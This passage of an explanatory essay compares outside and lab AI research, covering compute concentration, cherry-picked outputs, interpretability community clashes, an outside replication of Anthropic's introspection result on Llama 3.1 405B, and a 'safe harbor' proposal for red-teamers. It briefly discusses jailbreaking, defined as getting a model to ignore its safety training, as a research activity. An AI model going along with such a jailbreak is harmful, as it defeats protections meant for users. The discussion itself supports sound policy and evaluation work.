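| Sparse autoencoders | 5 to 50 million training vectors (September 2023) | 8 billion training vectors (October 2023) |

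In each row, the outsiders published first and the lab tested the idea on far more data. These pairs aren't a fair sample, because labs also had many ideas that no outsider could afford to test. But they suggest that outside work was weaker partly because outsiders lacked computing power and partly because they didn't run tests that were within their reach. kaiokendev could not have matched the 128 graphics processors that Meta used. Google's most informative control for written steps, however, replaced the working with a row of dots and needed only ordinary prompting, so any early GPT-3 user could have tried it.

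Some outsiders ran careful experiments with modest resources. Reynolds and McDonell compared several prompts on the same two models, and Nanda and colleagues checked their account of how a network does modular addition by removing parts of the network.

Outsiders also published much sooner than labs usually did. DeepMind announced Gopher 13 months after it started training the model. A senior OpenAI employee said the company had held back its GPT-3 paper for months. Fast publication spread mistakes too, such as janus's claim that RLHF had caused mode collapse in text-davinci-002.

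### Computing power

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the total computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The real shift may be larger, since companies are less likely to publish details of their machines.

Companies' share of the largest models rose even earlier. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* reports that industry's share of the biggest models went from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, citing an article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies alone and one to universities alone. Epoch AI chooses which models count as notable, so the count doesn't include every model.

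University researchers were also short of hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic in AI could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Gwern's workstation had two graphics processors, but EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX on 96, so the best-supplied volunteers had more hardware than most academics.

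Researchers could still publish small experiments, though these became less common. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers at leading language-processing conferences. Among those that stated how many graphics processors they used, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. The median reported computing capacity grew about fourteenfold.

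The effect of hardware on influence is less clear. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that citations correlate only modestly with the number of processors, and more strongly with total computing power. Institutions with little hardware also produced some highly cited papers. The correlations may not reflect an effect of computing itself, because an institution that can afford more of it can usually also hire better-known researchers.

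### Choosing the best outputs

Many early posts about prompts showed only outputs that the writer had picked by hand. Suppose that readers score a model's poems out of 100, and that the scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If someone generates n poems and publishes the best, its expected score is

50 + 10 × eₙ,

where eₙ is the average maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

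| Poems read | eₙ | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 |

If a better model averaged 65 with the same spread, the best of only four poems would also score about 75. These sample sizes are close to Gwern's own counts for the full GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a reader who saw only his published poems could have missed a 15-point improvement in the average.

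The same thing happens with questions that have a right answer. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5% and n = 50, this is 92%. One correct answer may show that the model can do the task, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model will succeed. Critics who collected only failures likewise had almost no evidence of how often the model failed.

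Reporting every attempt, as Robertson and Sabeti did in 2020, solves much of this and requires no extra resources. Labs picked their examples too. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 featured a story about unicorns that speak English, but the company said the story had taken ten tries.

### Missing baselines and changing models

Outsiders often tested a new method without a baseline, which is a simpler method or an unchanged condition to compare it with. Reynolds and McDonell, for example, had no baseline in their test of the branching interface. Such a test makes it hard to tell whether the model and the user would have done just as well without the new method.

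People who used GPT-3 through the API or AI Dungeon also risked the model changing without their knowledge or disappearing. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now rerun Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests or ask text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real. Anyone can still download GPT-2, however, and repeat nostalgebraist's experiments from 2020.

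Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outside testers often need a company to provide a model that stays the same, the base model as well as the finished assistant, and internal values such as logits. They add that when a closed chatbot refuses a request, a tester often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model, a separate filter or the website. Each source would call for a different explanation, so a tester could draw the wrong conclusion even from a large and careful sample of refusals.

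### Where the labs' methods fell short

Labs tested their models on thousands of questions, which made the scores more precise but didn't make up for poor questions. They usually used fixed tests and few wordings. Outsiders found that a different prompt or scoring method could change a result substantially. Brockman found this with GPT-3 on a test of word meanings, and EleutherAI found it with MMLU.

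Fixed tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for. No standard benchmark included prompts to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" or to pick a random number a hundred times. Outsiders found these oddities by spending many hours trying things without a plan. Labs could have done the same but had less reason to.

Commercial secrecy limited what labs published. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and offered 45 through an API. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training text or the length of training for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI also found that developers became less open in 2025 after becoming more open the year before. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University summary of the report.

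As a result, outsiders can read many of the labs' results but not check them. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues wrote that no leading company had published a reproducible test of how well its safeguards worked. They quoted civil society organisations, which had warned against letting companies "assign and mark their own homework". A company has an interest in reporting that its product is safe, even if its staff are careful and honest.

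Outside researchers can check a lab's work more easily when the lab publishes enough detail. Epoch AI could correct DeepMind's Chinchilla formula from a graph, and Nanda's team could try Anthropic's Jacobian lens on an open model from Alibaba. But a test on another model can show only whether a result is general, not whether the lab was right about its own model.

### Two groups of interpretability researchers

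Academics complained that people who learned interpretability on forums were repeating work that universities had already published. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this to two communities that studied the insides of language models but had little contact with each other.

One community consisted of academics in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Since 2016 they had been publishing analyses of what networks learn about grammar, and in 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP, which soon became very popular. The other formed around the term "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah introduced in 2020 while at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer and which many researchers had come to distrust.

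When Olah and his colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, they attracted newcomers from outside natural language processing and even outside machine learning. Many of the newcomers worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023, this community shared most of its results on blogs, LessWrong, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against formal publication because it might help others build dangerous systems. Academics who didn't read the forums often didn't know this research existed. The division between academics and this community was not the same as the one between labs and independent researchers, since Anthropic's staff were central to the community.

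When these researchers started publishing at academic conferences in 2023, academics complained on social media that the newcomers were ignoring earlier research. One wrote that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier to read a particular fact, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Two academic teams had already used the method in 2020.

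Reading earlier academic work could have saved researchers effort. By 2019 academics had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones, which showed how easily a probe could mislead. In January 2025 researchers reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) summarises the newcomers' reply that their detailed accounts of a network's mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier methods. Defenders on the forums added that two groups can study the same topic without doing the same technical work, and that restating an old idea can help a field. One interpretability researcher found much academic work uninteresting because it judged explanations by whether people found them helpful. The researcher admitted to not having read widely and said this view might be chauvinism.

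Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the academic community, and much of their evidence of a clash comes from tweets, but anyone can check the dates of the patching papers. They acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of attention heads (parallel parts of an attention step) work together, and they credit the newer community with popularizing interpretability and attracting money and people.

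*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two communities as increasingly converging under Olah's term, and counts research as far back as 1986 as part of the field's history.

### An attempt to replicate Claude's introspection

In 2026, an outsider's test of an Anthropic result was much more careful than most early experiments with GPT-3. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported that Claude could sometimes notice changes to its internal activity. He added a vector representing a concept to the model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

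To pass Lindsey's strict test, a model had to give a coherent reply that reported an injected thought and named the right concept, both before the model's own text could reveal that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed on about 20% of attempts at the best injection layer and strength. Base models showed no such ability.

This could mean that large models with enough further training can generally introspect, or that only Claude can. An independent researcher tried to find out by testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that has also had further training, on eight rented Nvidia H100 processors. The tests used two of Lindsey's concepts, love and text in capital letters. The researcher added the vectors at layer 84 of 126, at five strengths and with two prompt formats, and made 20 attempts with each combination of concept, strength and format, or 400 in all. Another 80 attempts served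 as controls, with no vector added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies.

Llama never passed, and it never falsely claimed to detect a thought in the control attempts. At low strengths it wrote normally but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense, such as the word "caps" repeated dozens of times. Trying more finely spaced strengths and three other layers made no difference.

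If Llama had matched Claude's 20% success rate at any one of these settings, it would have had about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of failing all 20 trials. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect an effect of that size. But a model with a 5% success rate would have a 36% chance of failing all 20, so the experiment could easily have missed a rarer ability at a single setting.

The researcher listed several other reasons for caution. To save money, the researcher ran the model with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which might have disturbed its internal activity. Anthropic's code for adding the vectors may have worked differently, and the experiment used only two concepts. The result counts against the idea that introspection is a general property of large models with further training, but the researcher's conclusion that it rules this out is a little too strong given these limits.

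Other outside experiments found weaker signs of introspection. In one, open models detected that something was unusual but could not identify it. In another, a signal appeared in the later layers of a Qwen model but faded before the output. The researcher suspected that Anthropic's training of the assistant character explains why Claude differs, but called this a weakly held conclusion. Only Anthropic can test it directly, because nobody else can add a vector to Claude's residual stream or compare versions of Claude with different training.

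The researcher published the code and all the judged replies, and admitted expecting at least some positive results. Early GPT-3 users rarely shared this much. A reader who doubts the judge can reread the replies, and anyone with the money can repeat the test with more concepts.

### Protecting outside testers

Llama's weights let researchers work without a company's permission. People who test closed models can lose their accounts or, in principle, be sued. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 that included a member of EleutherAI, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training.

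"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reported that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. It withheld the details of most cases to protect the people involved, but described one artist who showed that Midjourney's software reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. The paper reported no lawsuit by an AI company against a safety researcher, but noted that companies could try to use US laws against hacking and against bypassing copy protection.

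Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The rules would require them to protect users' privacy and usually to give the company up to 90 days before publishing details of a flaw. Under a "technical safe harbor", the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would give them a fair appeal if it did. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges.

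Longpre and colleagues proposed that legal protection depend on what a person had done, not on whether they claimed to be a researcher, so a criminal who caused harm or broke the rules would lose it. To prevent wrongful suspensions, they suggested that universities and non-profits could vet researchers in advance, so that companies couldn't just favour people they liked. Vetting would work less well for researchers without an institution, who would depend more on the appeals process.

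OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It is unclear whether "academic" would include a self-taught researcher. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours only for conventional security research, and they reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

There is little evidence of how much research these rules prevent. It comes mainly from informal conversations among the proposal's authors and their colleagues, and it leaves out people who were too worried to start. But the proposal would place little burden on companies, and a researcher who needs the same account for other work has good reason to avoid a risky test.

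### Working outside the labs in 2026

Independent researchers now have better models to study than they did in 2020, although the leading models remain closed. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading ones, whereas after GPT-3 appeared, researchers waited nearly two years for the weights of a model as large. Outsiders can therefore study many new abilities fairly soon after they appear, but not the newest ones or anything that depends on a company's private training.

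A large model can still be expensive to run after it has been downloaded, as the introspection test showed. Public computing could help. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether such schemes will reach people at poorer institutions. People with no institution may find it even harder to get access.

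AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have changed the work more than any grant has. An agent can now do much of the kind of programming that took Leahy and EleutherAI's volunteers so much time, including jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have also automated parts of interpretability research.

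Coding agents should make it easier for one person to add the baselines, repeated runs and larger samples that early outside work lacked. They also make it easier to write a convincing report of an experiment one doesn't fully understand, so other people will have more to check. The labs use the same agents and can afford to run many more of them. Agents therefore help outsiders much more with a shortage of programming time than with a shortage of computing power, and they don't provide access to a closed model's weights.
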